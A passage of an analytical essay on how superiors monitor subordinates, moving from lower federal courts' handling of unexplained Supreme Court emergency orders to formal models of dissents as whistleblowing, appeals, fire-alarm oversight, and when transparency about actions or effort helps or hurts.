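The Court reasoned in *Wilcox* that the government would suffer more if a removed officer stayed in power than a wrongly removed officer would suffer from losing the job for a while. But Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Boyle*, counted only one sentence in *Wilcox* that hinted at who was likely to win the lawsuit, and accused the majority of "layering nothing on nothing." Justice Kavanaugh supported the stay but wanted the Court to take up the case immediately, because a stay alone could leave lower courts with "extended uncertainty and confusion" about the old precedent.

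The Maryland judge therefore had a full precedent that conflicted with a short interim order. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Presses Jackson on 'Mystifying' Emergency Docket Orders* (2026) reports that Richard Gergel, a trial judge in South Carolina, raised the same difficulty with Justice Jackson at a public event in 2026. He asked whether judges should apply the brief stay decision or "follow 50 years of precedent."

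By the end of June 2026, the Court had overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. On the same day, it held that the president could not dismiss Federal Reserve governors, as Techdirt describes. Lower courts now know much more about the rule behind *Wilcox*, but this doesn't show that a judge who followed the old precedent in June 2025 was disobedient.

### The charge of defiance

In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court let the administration stop paying certain teacher-training grants because claims for such money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. William Young, a trial judge in Massachusetts, later ruled against the National Institutes of Health for cancelling research grants. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court suspended the part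 of Young's ruling that restored the grants but left in force the part that struck down the agency's internal guidance on which research to fund.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that lower-court judges may disagree with the Court's decisions but are "never free to defy them." He counted three recent cases in which the Court had to step in: this one, *Boyle*, and a deportation case in which a trial judge had tried to enforce an order that the Court had stayed.

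The deportation case is his best example, because the judge did not have to work out how one case bears on another. The Washington Examiner's *Lower court clashes with the Supreme Court are exploding* (2026) recounts that Kagan had opposed the stay but wrote that she did not see how a trial court could compel compliance with a stayed order. *Boyle* is his weakest example, because *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally in force.

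The NIH case is harder to judge. *California* had given a reason, and Gorsuch pointed out that Young had cited its dissents as "persuasive authority." A judge who had merely misunderstood the majority would have had little reason to cite the dissents. But Young also argued that the two cases differed, and four justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, agreed. In their view, because Young could strike down the general guidance, he could also undo the cancellations that followed from it.

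The justices split 5–4 on each half of the August order. Four would have suspended all of Young's ruling and four none of it, so only Justice Barrett supported the complete outcome. If the justices could not agree on how far *California* reached, Young's overly narrow reading of it is weak evidence that he was defying them. In *174. Justice Gorsuch's Attack on Lower Courts*, Vladeck makes the related complaint that Gorsuch's opinion would be more convincing if it "showed more of its work."

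Young answered at a September hearing that his court would "absolutely obey" the Supreme Court's precedents. A judge might say this whether he had misread *California* or resisted it, so we learn little from the statement. Allison Burroughs, another Massachusetts trial judge, responded more sharply in a ruling on Harvard's federal funding. She called the criticism "unhelpful and unnecessary" when judges had to reconcile existing precedents with interim orders that seemed to set them aside with little explanation.

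Some judges appointed by Trump also want more explanation. Neomi Rao of the federal appeals court in Washington said that if the justices want better compliance, "it would be helpful to say a little bit more," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Say Justices Need to Give More Emergency Docket Guidance* (2025).

Lawyers also disagree about whether interim orders bind judges in other cases. McFadden and Kapoor (2026) argue for treating a majority opinion that grants emergency relief as precedent, and would extend this to explained refusals. They reject Huang's proposal that lower courts treat the orders as signals whose weight depends on the type of order and the stage of the case. More than 175 former judges told the Court in a March 2026 brief that unexplained orders should not bind trial courts in different cases, according to *Stare decisis amicus brief* (2026). Until the Court settles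 this, two judges who want to obey it could read the same order the same way and still reach opposite decisions.

### How many judges find the orders unclear

The New York Times sent questions to more than 400 federal judges in 2025, and 65 answered, 28 of them Republican nominees and 37 Democratic. Twelve agreed that lower courts had enough guidance on how to apply the emergency orders, 48 disagreed, and five were neutral. Even if all 12 who agreed were Republican nominees, the other 16 Republican nominees did not agree.

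The sample is unlikely to represent the judiciary, as the Times acknowledged. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Federal Judges Believe We Are in the Midst* (2025) criticises the survey as selective. The unhappiest judges may have been the most likely to reply. The Times also deliberately included districts that had handled major challenges to the administration, and challengers tend to file where they expect sympathetic judges.

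The survey also can't show how often confusion causes wrong decisions, because a judge who wanted to resist the Court would have reason to call its orders unclear.

The Court's record of granting stays is also a poor measure of disobedience by lower courts. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted 27 emergency orders in cases about the administration between January 2025 and January 2026, 21 of which favoured the administration. But these cases are not a representative sample of lower-court rulings, because the challengers chose where to sue and the government's lawyers chose which defeats to take to the Court.

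### One order that fits two rules

An unexplained outcome can leave a loyal judge unsure how to decide the next case, as a dispute over immigration shows. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. In 2025, the administration ended this status for Venezuelans, and a trial court in California postponed the change. The Supreme Court put that postponement on hold without explanation, as the D.C. Circuit (2026) later noted. At least two rules could have produced the Supreme Court's order, and they can lead to different results for Syrians, whose status the administration also tried to end.

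| Possible rule behind the stay | Venezuela | Syria, if delay would do the government little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Courts may not review these decisions, except on constitutional grounds | The government may end the status now | The government may end the status now |
| Courts may review them, but may not postpone them if delay would seriously harm the government | The government may end the status now, if delay would do serious harm | A court may postpone the change |

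Suppose that 20 judges in 100 would block the Syrian decision whatever the Supreme Court wanted. The other 80 loyally apply the rule they think the Court adopted. Those who think it adopted the second rule find that delay would do little harm, so they block the decision too. The share of blocking orders that are disobedient therefore depends on how well the Court has conveyed the first rule.

| What the 80 loyal judges know | Loyal judges who block | Disobedient judges who block | Share of blocking orders that are disobedient |
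|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they split evenly | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| A strong hint, so 80% choose the first rule | 16 | 20 | 56% |
| The rule itself, which 5% misread | 4 | 20 | 83% |

Real judges did have a hint. When the government asked for the Venezuelan stay, and again when it obtained a second one, it argued first that courts could not review these decisions. But the Court had not said it accepted that argument.

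Trial courts then blocked the changes for both Syrians and Haitians, and the appeals courts refused to suspend those rulings in February and March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe*. The appeals court's reasoning in the Haitian case fits the second rule. The majority relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm to the government, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, and quoted the trial judge's finding that the government had failed to "name a single concrete harm from maintaining the status quo."

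This time, the justices took both cases at once and heard argument, much as Kavanaugh had recommended in *Boyle*, rather than issue another brief stay. In *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026), the Supreme Court announced the first rule, over three dissents. It also found that the Haitians were unlikely to prove their one constitutional claim, that the administration had acted because of race. The Court remarked that lower courts had "nevertheless" continued to block such decisions after the Venezuelan stays. That is accurate, but those courts had seen only the stays, not the rule.

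A judge who now blocks one of these decisions on non-constitutional grounds can no longer claim that the rule was unclear. But if judges stop doing so, observers still won't know why they blocked the earlier ones. Judges who had misread the stays would stop because they now know the rule, but so would judges who had exploited the lack of explanation, because everyone could now see their defiance. A judge who still wanted to resist could rely on constitutional claims, which the new rule leaves open.

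## Dissents, appeals and other warnings from third parties

Even when its rule is clear, a superior that has not seen the facts can't tell whether a particular exclusion was right. But the losing party has seen them, and so have all three judges on a court of appeals panel. If one of these observers warns the superior about wrong decisions and keeps quiet about right ones, the superior can tell compliant exclusions from non-compliant ones.

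*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) applied this idea to Congress and the agencies it supervises. In what the paper called police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for violations itself, for example by holding hearings, reading documents and commissioning scientific studies (examples from MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the article). In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, and waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are often more efficient than patrols, so a legislature that seldom investigates has not necessarily given up control.

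Higher courts can do little to monitor lower courts on their own, because they have to wait for cases to reach them. They rely on warnings from others, including appeals, dissenting opinions, briefs from interest groups and requests for review from the Solicitor General. Any of these makes a higher court more likely to review a case. But if a dissent makes review more likely, we might expect the majority to give way before anyone writes one.

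### A judge who can warn the superior

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014), in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, model this situation with a higher court (cut-point H), a lower-court majority (cut-point L) and an observer (cut-point W), who could be the third judge on the panel, an interest group or the Solicitor General. As in Cameron and colleagues' model, the lower court is stricter with the police than the higher court, so the higher court trusts admissions and suspects exclusions.

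The lower court and the observer both see the case facts, x. The lower court admits or excludes the evidence, and the observer then decides whether to dissent. Dissenting lowers her payoff by d. The higher court sees the outcome and any dissent, but learns x only if it conducts a review, which lowers its payoff by k.

When an outcome is wrong, each player loses the distance between x and that player's own cut-point, so the higher court cares a lot about large errors and little about small ones. Only the higher court knows k, so the lower court can never be certain of a review. If the higher court reverses, the lower court loses ε and the observer loses a share of that, αε. A judge on the same panel probably shares this loss, since she may have to hear the case again, but an interest group may not.

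### Why the warnings are true, and why rare ones carry more weight

The observer gains from a dissent only if it leads to a reversal. The higher court learns the facts before it reverses, so it will affirm a correct exclusion even if she dissents. She therefore never dissents from a correct exclusion, because doing so would lower her utility by d without changing the outcome. If the higher court could reverse because of a dissent alone, an observer more lenient than the higher court would have a reason to mislead it.

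She dissents from a wrong exclusion when

(W − x − αε) × (increase in the chance of review) > d.

The left side is largest when x is low, so she dissents from the worst errors, those below some point w. If the lower court starts excluding evidence at c, a dissent tells the higher court that x lies between c and w. With facts spread evenly, the higher court then expects to gain

H − (c + w)/2

from a review, and it reviews if k is lower than this. Raising w adds less serious errors to the ones she reports, so each dissent becomes weaker evidence of a serious error and is less likely to bring a review. Judges know about this problem. Justice Ginsburg warned in 1990 of the "danger of crying wolf too often."

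The Solicitor General and interest groups are better than dissenting appeals judges at getting the Supreme Court to take a case. Beim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because appeals judges write hundreds of dissents a year, while the other warnings are relatively rare. They acknowledge that the Solicitor General also has skilled lawyers and deals with the justices regularly.

### How too many warnings reduce compliance

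If the chance of review is q, a lower court that excludes evidence against the higher court's wishes gains (1 − q)(x − L) on average and loses qε. It therefore gives way, and admits the evidence, when x is below

L + εq/(1 − q).

In the paper's numerical example, L = 0, H = 0.8, ε = 0.8 and k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the facts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows what happens in a thousand cases as the observer becomes more willing to dissent. The last column combines the higher court's losses from wrong outcomes and from reviews.

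| Observer dissents from wrong exclusions below | Lower court gives way below | Wrong exclusions before review | Dissents | Chance of review after a dissent | Higher court's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observer | 0.22 | 580 | 0 | – | 150 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 114 |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 357 | 0 | 36% | 60 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 431 | 231 | 32% | 81 |
| 0.80 (all of them) | 0.28 | 519 | 519 | 26% | 117 |

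An observer who would dissent only below 0.22 has no effect, because the lower court already gives way there. Between 0.22 and 0.44, the lower court gives way just far enough to avoid a dissent, so the threat improves its decisions even though no dissent ever occurs.

At 0.44, warnings from observers can no longer increase compliance, because they can give the higher court at most full knowledge of the facts. Even with that knowledge, the higher court would gain only 0.36 from reviewing such a case, so it would review only 36 percent of the time. At that rate, the lower court is just willing to take the risk.

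If the observer dissents even above 0.44, her dissents become less alarming, so the higher court responds to fewer of them. The lower court then becomes more willing to defy the higher court, even in cases where it used to comply. If she reports every wrong exclusion, the higher court is still better off than with no observer, but it loses almost twice as much as it would if she stayed silent above 0.44.

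### Why an ally warns too often

The higher court can get more compliance with an observer whose preferences are closer to the lower court's than with one who shares its own preferences exactly. In the example, with d = 0.04 and no share of the reversal cost, an observer with the higher court's preferences (W = 0.8) dissents below about 0.65, and the lower court gives way only below about 0.35. An observer with W = 0.61 would dissent below 0.44 and secure as much compliance as possible.

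The ally dissents too often because she chooses after the lower court has ruled. She considers whether reversing this exclusion is worth the trouble, but ignores how her readiness to dissent affects the lower court's decisions. Beim and colleagues show that she would still dissent too often even if dissenting were no burden to her and she treated the higher court's burden of review as her own. In the example, she would then dissent below about 0.63. They suggest that a judge who deals with the same higher court for years might build a reputation for dissenting only from serious errors.

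Some of these results depend on x and k being uniformly distributed. The pattern in the table, in which compliance is flat, then rises, then falls as the observer becomes readier to dissent, holds for other distributions too. But the table takes her readiness as given. To derive it from her preferences and costs, Beim and colleagues use the fact that the more she dissents, the less each dissent raises the chance of review. Their *Supporting Information for "Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy"* proves this fact only for uniform distributions. The proofs of when an observer improves compliance at all, and of how compliance changes with W, d and α, rely on this fact.

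The game can also have several equilibria, and Beim and colleagues pick the one with the most compliance. In some cases, there is an equilibrium in which the observer's costly opinion signals that an error was minor, which makes review less likely. They compare such opinions to concurrences, in which a judge agrees with the result but writes separately. The higher court's inference from an opinion therefore depends partly on when it expects the observer to write one.

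### Whose dissents lead to review

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015), in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, tested the model on full circuits' decisions to rehear panel decisions, which they do in only about 1 percent of cases. The data cover 1986 to 2002 and combine every panel decision that a full circuit agreed to rehear with a random sample of the others. The resulting sample has 5,589 decisions, 792 of them reheard, and is weighted in the same kind of way as in Carrubba and Clark's test.

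They scored each judge's ideology using the appointing president and the senators from the judge's home state. If a panel's middle judge was more liberal than the circuit's middle judge, they treated the panel's most conservative member as the potential whistleblower and the panel's liberal decisions as suspicious. For conservative panels, they did the reverse. This let them identify the potential whistleblower without looking at who dissented. Most earlier studies, including Carrubba and Clark's, had treated all dissents alike.

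When the whistleblower dissented from a suspicious decision, the chance of a rehearing was 17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 26 percent) if she had the same ideology score as the panel's middle judge, and 3 percent if her score was as far as possible from that judge's. This fits the model, in which a judge inclined to agree with the majority dissents only from serious errors.

Dissents also mattered more when the panel was ideologically far from the full circuit, and so had more room to make serious errors.

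| Panel's distance from the full circuit | Chance of rehearing a unanimous suspicious decision | Chance after a whistleblower's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest | 5% | 51% |
| 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.7% | 11% |
| None | 0.3% | 4% |

When a decision went against the panel's leaning, a dissent still raised the chance of a rehearing, but the dissenter's distance from the majority made no difference. This suggests that an ally's dissent doesn't carry weight only because it points to a plain legal mistake by the majority. If it did, it should have carried more weight than an opponent's in these cases too.

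The evidence on reversals fits the model less well. Full circuits reversed 68 percent of the decisions they reheard. In the model, they should reverse every decision that drew a whistleblower's dissent, but they did not. They were also less likely to reverse when the dissenter was far from the majority, so distant dissenters may sometimes object to decisions the full circuit thinks are right, which the model rules out. For unanimous decisions, Beim and colleagues expected fewer reversals when the silent whistleblower was further from the majority, but the data did not clearly show this.

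The study measures how full circuits respond to dissents but not how panels respond to the threat of one. It therefore does not test the model's most surprising prediction, that too many dissents make a lower court comply less.

### Panels with judges from both parties

To detect the effect of the threat of dissent, researchers have to compare panels that include a potential dissenter with panels that don't, whether or not anyone dissents. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, Cross and Tiller (1998) made this comparison using decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington from 1991 to 1995. The cases involved the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024.

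Cross and Tiller assumed that judges appointed by Republican presidents preferred conservative policies and those appointed by Democrats preferred liberal ones. The table shows how often panels deferred to the agency.

| Panel | Agency's policy suited the majority | Agency's policy did not suit the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Judges from both parties | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

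The right-hand column covers cases in which the majority had a political reason to disobey the doctrine. One-party panels, which had no potential whistleblower, deferred a third of the time in these cases, and mixed panels deferred almost twice as often. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But in a regression that used all the cases and controlled for other factors, the effect of a one-party panel was close to, but short of, the usual standard of significance (p = 0.09).

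Mixed panels also deferred more often than one-party panels when the agency's policy suited the majority, which the possibility of a whistleblower does not explain. The gap was 13 percentage points in those cases (left-hand column) and 29 when the policy did not suit the majority (right-hand column). The difference between those gaps is about 16 points, with a standard error of about 18. The 13-point gap could be chance, as Cross and Tiller point out, but there are too few cases to show that a potential dissenter matters only when the majority is tempted to disobey.

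Deference is also an imperfect measure of obedience because *Chevron* allowed courts to reject an agency's reading if the statute was clear or the reading was unreasonable, so a panel that refused to defer might have been applying the doctrine correctly.

Cross and Tiller doubted that fear of reversal was the main explanation. The Supreme Court reviewed few such cases, and it was fairly conservative at the time, so Republican majorities had little to fear from it. Yet those majorities often deferred to liberal agencies. Cross and Tiller thought it more likely that the third judge made the others notice that they were bending the doctrine to suit their politics. If so, she made them comply by arguing with them in private, without the Supreme Court learning anything.

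Spitzer and Talley list several other possible reasons why mixed panels are more moderate. Judges may compromise to keep good relations with colleagues, or like-minded judges may push one another to extremes when they sit together. In Spitzer and Talley's own model, a judge in the minority has the strongest incentive to look for information, which can then change the majority's mind. They cite a 2011 study by Boyd and colleagues that compared male and female judges in 13 areas of law and found that the panel's makeup mattered in only one, sex discrimination in employment. In those cases, men were much more likely to vote for the liberal side when a woman sat with them. Boyd and colleagues think the women had useful information about how such discrimination works.

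All these explanations predict that mixed panels will decide more moderately, so moderation alone can't show that judges fear a warning. Better evidence would come from panels that change their behaviour when the court above them changes. Beim and colleagues report that Kim (2008) and Kastellec (2011) found that panel votes depended on how the panel's politics compared with the full circuit's. However, Linkous and Tiller argue in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine* that Kim neglected how legal doctrine constrains a majority, and so wrongly rejected the whistleblower theory.

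### Appeals as warnings

The losing party can also warn the superior by appealing. Kastellec describes a 1995 model by Shavell in which judges all want correct outcomes but make mistakes, and the losing party knows whether the judge made one. If an appeals court is more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones, an appeal can be worth its cost only to losing parties who should have won.

For example, suppose that winning is worth $100,000 to the loser, an appeal costs $50,000, and the appeals court reverses 80 percent of wrong decisions and 20 percent of right ones. A loser who should have won gains $30,000 on average by appealing, while one who deserved to lose would lose another $30,000. If 10 of 100 decisions are wrong, only the ten people who should have won appeal, and the court corrects eight of the mistakes on average. If it instead reviewed ten decisions at random, it would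 on average correct 0.8 mistakes and create 1.8 new ones. Shavell likewise found that relying on litigants works better than random review.

This sorting can fail. If the appeals court believes that only wronged parties appeal, it has reason to reverse every decision that is appealed, and then parties who deserved to lose will want to appeal too. In a 2006 model, Cameron and Kornhauser found that with one appeals court, the sorting works only if trial courts are accurate enough. If trial judges have too many cases for their resources, people who deserved to lose may appeal in large numbers.

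A second appeals court above the first can deter groundless appeals. Suppose someone rightly loses a case, appeals, and persuades the middle court to reverse the decision. The opponent, who knows that the original decision was right, will appeal to the top court, which will restore it. The first appeal is therefore not worth making. In equilibrium, only wronged parties appeal, and the middle court correctly reverses. The top court has this effect even though it rarely hears a case. But it must be more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones, or people who deserved to lose could appeal all the way to the top.

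Cameron and Kornhauser conclude that a court system never needs more than three tiers, the number the federal courts have. Their result depends on judges having the same aims. If the top court disagrees with the courts below about the law, an appeal may show only that the loser expects the top court to be sympathetic. Appeals are also more useful for detecting bad outcomes than bad rules, since winning parties seldom appeal.

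### What silence means

Usually, fewer than 10 percent of decisions by the courts of appeals draw a dissent, but the rest don't necessarily comply with what a higher court would want. In the earlier example, there are no dissents when the observer would dissent below 0.44, yet 357 of the lower court's 557 exclusions of evidence, or 64 percent, are wrong. There are also no dissents when there is no observer. A superior that judged its subordinates by the number of warnings would therefore give the best and worst rows of the table the same score.

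Unless the observer reports every error, its silence doesn't prove that an exclusion was right. In the example, however, the lower court gives way less when the observer reports every error than when the observer is more selective. The superior therefore has to choose between being able to trust the observer's silence and getting better decisions.

An observer may also keep quiet because a warning would hurt her too much. In the example, an observer with W = 0.9 improves compliance most if she bears about 36 percent of the lower court's reversal cost, because this discourages her from dissenting over small errors. If she bears more than about 71 percent, the lower court can ignore her. Loyalty to colleagues can therefore help the superior, as long as it is not too strong.

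The information in an observer's silence also depends on what the observer wants. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, discuss a model by Prendergast in which people complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit but not when the official wrongly grants one. Similarly, students complain to a professor about an assistant's low grades but not about high ones. A lack of complaints is then some evidence that the official is not too strict, but no evidence against the official being too generous.

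By contrast, an opponent's silence can be reassuring. Cameron and Gordon point out that an election challenger gains from exposing anything the incumbent did wrong. If the challenger knows the facts and voters can easily check his claims, his silence suggests that the incumbent did well. If voters can't check his claims, they may disbelieve even a true accusation, so he has less reason to make one.

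The superior may not know whether an observer is independent or captured, meaning that its interests now lie with the subordinate. Suppose half of a disloyal subordinate's exclusions are wrong, and an independent observer warns about 80 percent of the wrong ones, while a captured observer never warns. If the superior knows the observer is independent, silence lowers the chance that an exclusion is wrong from 50 to 17 percent. If the observer is captured, the chance stays at 50 percent.

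After a hundred exclusions without a warning, the superior can be almost certain that it does not have a disloyal subordinate watched by an independent observer. But the subordinate could still be loyal, or it could be disloyal and the observer captured. Neither case would produce warnings, so further silence would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, the superior has to review some of the decisions that nobody complained about.

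## Whether to observe outcomes, conduct or reasons

If a subordinate's decisions don't show whether it complies, its superior can also look at the facts, the written opinion or the warnings of people who know the case. But a superior may get worse decisions by watching more closely if it can't promise in advance how it will use what it learns. A theorem about employment contracts seems to imply that a superior should look at everything, but it assumes that the superior can make such promises.

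### Why more information helps under a contract

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who sees how a job turned out but not how hard the worker tried. The employer can make pay depend on the result, x. But the result also depends on luck, so a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it. Holmström asked when it helps to add a second piece of evidence, y, to the contract. It helps if and only if y is informative, meaning that it reveals something about the worker's effort, a, that x does not. It is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y splits into two parts:

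f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

Effort appears only in the second part, which doesn't contain y. Once the employer knows x, each value of y has the same probability whatever the worker did, so by Bayes' rule observing y can't change the employer's beliefs about the worker's effort. Economists call this result the informativeness principle.

For example, suppose a repairman's satisfaction is the square root of his pay in dollars, minus 4 if he works hard, and he could get a satisfaction of 8 elsewhere. A machine keeps running with probability 80 percent if he works hard and 40 percent if he doesn't. The cheapest contract that makes him work hard pays $196 if the machine runs and $16 if it breaks down, or $160 on average. If the employer could see his effort, a flat $144 for working hard would be enough.

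Suppose the repairman also has a supervisor who reports whether he worked hard, but is right only 60 percent of the time, whatever happens to the machine. If she reports that he worked hard, the best contract pays him $196 when the machine runs and $81 when it breaks down. If she reports that he didn't, it pays $163 and $2. The average payment falls to $156, so even this unreliable supervisor is worth hiring if she costs less than $4.

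Holmström notes that the theorem doesn't show how valuable a signal is, so an informative one may not be worth its cost. It may also be useless if the parties are limited to simple contracts. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk, since he can bear all the risk himself. Holmström's proof also assumes that the worker has a single best level of effort under the original contract, and he did not determine when this is true. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, re-examine the principle, which they say is widely believed to be the most robust result in its field.

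The bigger difficulty is that many superiors have no such contract. The Supreme Court can't set a judge's pay, and voters can only choose whether to re-elect a politician. Holmström notes that firms often use information about workers that no contract mentions, and that concern for their own reputation keeps firms from abusing it. Without a contract or a reputation to protect, a superior will do whatever seems best after seeing the evidence. The subordinate knows this, so it acts to leave a good impression.

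### When watching the decision makes it worse

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks what a superior should observe when the subordinate mainly wants to look competent. He distinguishes the subordinate's action from its consequence, which in his model is whether the action turned out to be right. A court's decision to exclude evidence is an action in Prat's sense, though writers on this subject usually call it an outcome.

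His numerical example can be told as a story about fund managers. Each manager bets that a share will rise or fall, and the two are equally likely. Half the managers are able and half are ordinary, but no manager knows which he is. Each gets a private hunch about the share. An able manager's hunch is always right when the share is going to rise, but no better than a coin toss when it is going to fall. An ordinary manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss in either case.

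Out of 800 managers who follow their hunches, 500 bet correctly. Of those 500, 300 are able, compared with 100 of the 300 who bet wrongly. (Prat prints this second share as 2/5, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3. The slip doesn't affect his argument.) The table shows what investors would conclude about a manager if they expected every manager to follow his own hunch.

| Bet | What the share did | Chance he is able, if investors see only whether the bet succeeded | Chance he is able, if they also see the bet |
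|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rose | 60% | 67% |
| Rise | Fell | 33% | 50% |
| Fall | Rose | 33% | 0% |
| Fall | Fell | 60% | 50% |

When investors see only whether a manager's bet succeeded, he looks best by being right as often as possible, so he follows his hunch. When they also see which bet he made, a manager who bets that the share will rise looks at least as able as one who bets that it will fall, whatever the share does. Suppose a manager has a hunch that the share will fall, and this hunch has a two-in-three chance of being right. On average, investors will put the probability that he is able at 33 percent if he follows the hunch and 56 percent if he bets on a rise.

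So the managers can't all follow their hunches once investors see the bets, and they all make the same bet instead. Showing investors the bets therefore lowers the success rate from 62.5 to 50 percent and stops investors from learning anything about which managers are able.

Managers whose bets are visible to investors ignore their hunches only if one hunch is much stronger evidence of high ability than the other. If able managers also recognised at least 75 percent of the shares that were going to fall, managers would follow their hunches even when investors saw their bets. Investors would then gain from seeing the bets, because they would learn more about ability and the bets wouldn't change.

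When secrecy helps, it is hard to maintain. After a manager has bet, investors always want to see the bet, because they learn more about him from it than from the result alone. Prat shows that investors tend to learn most from looking afterwards in the cases where they should have promised not to look. The superior therefore has to commit to looking less, whereas the inspector who would rather stop visiting clean restaurants has to commit to visiting them.

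A superior can still observe some actions. In the example, managers follow their hunches if investors always learn the result and see at most two in seven bets, chosen at random. If investors learn the result only half the time, the limit drops to two in 13. If they never learn it, managers stop following their hunches when there is any chance that investors will see the bet. Prat proves more generally that the more likely a superior is to see consequences, the more often it can observe actions without discouraging subordinates from following their hunches.

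A higher court that sees only "admit" or "exclude" is in the worst position by this standard, because it sees the action but must spend resources on a review to learn whether it was right. The pandering in Hirsch and colleagues' model has a similar cause, although the loyal lower court wants to avoid reversal rather than seem clever. Prat's argument applies best to subordinates whose careers depend on seeming able, which is less true of appeals judges with life tenure.

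Prat's evidence is suggestive at most. A 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitor pension funds closely and discuss strategy with the managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. This fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund may differ in other ways. Prat also cites the Supreme Court's reasoning in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that people who expect their remarks to become public may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". More than 30 countries with open-government laws allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding.

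### When consequences are a poor guide

Observing consequences can also do harm if some mistakes are much worse than others. This is the main finding of *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012), and it qualifies Prat's advice. An expert who wants to look able will try to be right as often as possible, but the superior may prefer her to be wrong often if that avoids a disaster.

Suppose a bridge inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a bridge is unsafe. Leaving an unsafe bridge open costs $100 million, and closing a safe one costs $10 million. Closing the bridge has an expected cost of $8 million, against $20 million for leaving it open. But the inspector will be right 80 percent of the time if she leaves it open, and being right shows her ability. If her superior will find out whether the bridge was safe, she has a reason to leave it open, even though that choice is more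 expensive on average.

Fox and Van Weelden also show that if everyone already strongly expects one state of the world, the superior should never observe both the action and its consequences. If learning the consequences helps the superior, it does better to see only the consequences.

In these models, the superior doubts the subordinate's competence. Fox (2007), in *Government transparency and policymaking*, considers doubts about the subordinate's aims. A voter worries that a lawmaker is an ideologue, and the lawmaker knows more than the voter about which policy is appropriate. Fox argues that making the lawmaker's choices easier to identify can then have bad consequences.

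Suppose a voter thinks her lawmaker is equally likely to be an ideologue, who always cuts spending, or unbiased, in which case he cuts it only when that is the right policy, which is half the time. If she sees his choice but not whether it was right, a cut lowers her belief that he is unbiased to 33 percent, and an increase raises it to 100 percent. An unbiased lawmaker who badly wants to be re-elected will therefore raise spending even when he knows a cut would be better. If she saw only whether the policy was right, success would raise her belief to 67 percent and failure would lower it to zero, so wanting re-election would give him a reason to choose the right policy.

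### Visible work and hidden work

A superior can also look at how much work went into a decision. Courts do this when they take a "hard look" at a government agency's regulations, checking whether the agency followed the required procedures, built a detailed record and answered objections. Courts are worse at judging the science and economics behind the regulations, and they never see much of the agency's analysis.

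Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an overseer who sees only some of an agency's effort. The agency chooses whether to regulate and how much visible and hidden effort to put in. Both kinds of effort improve the regulation. The overseer estimates the regulation's quality from the visible effort, then either accepts it or keeps the existing policy.

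For example, suppose quality is 4(√V + √H), where V is visible effort and H is hidden effort, and effort lowers the agency's payoff by (V + H)²/2. The overseer accepts a regulation only if it expects quality of at least 9.

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Agency's payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Overseer sees only visible effort | 2.45 | 0.47 | 9 | 4.74 |
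| Overseer sees both | 1.27 | 1.27 | 9 | 5.80 |

The overseer gets a better regulation than it would without oversight, but some of the agency's effort is wasted. The agency more than doubles its visible effort. This makes each further hour of work more burdensome, so the agency halves its hidden effort. If it divided the same total effort equally between the two, quality would be about 9.7.

The waste can also prevent a regulation that both sides would have liked. If leaving the existing policy in place is worth 5 to the agency, it won't regulate when the overseer sees only visible effort, because regulating would then be worth only 4.74 to it. It would regulate if the overseer could see everything.

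Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that the agency has no reason to hide its work, although bureaucrats are usually suspected of doing so. The overseer can't credibly threaten to reject a regulation that it prefers to the existing policy, so it can't use what it learns to demand more effort. Forcing disclosure would therefore achieve little, and making disclosure easier or giving the overseer more expertise would help more.

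These results assume that the two kinds of effort don't strongly affect each other. If careful public consultation made the hidden analysis much more productive, asking for more consultation could also lead to more analysis.

Checking visible effort also works better against laziness than against wrong aims. If society loses nothing from the agency's effort, because the staff would otherwise have wasted the time, oversight in the example raises the value of the regulation from 8 to 9. Society would even benefit from an overseer more sceptical of regulation than society is, as long as the agency didn't give up. If instead society does bear the burden of the effort, and agrees with the overseer that the existing policy is worth 9, it gets 4.74 with oversight, 6 without it and 9 if the agency never regulates. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that in this situation such oversight is never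 better than the better of two cruder policies, leaving the agency alone or banning regulation.

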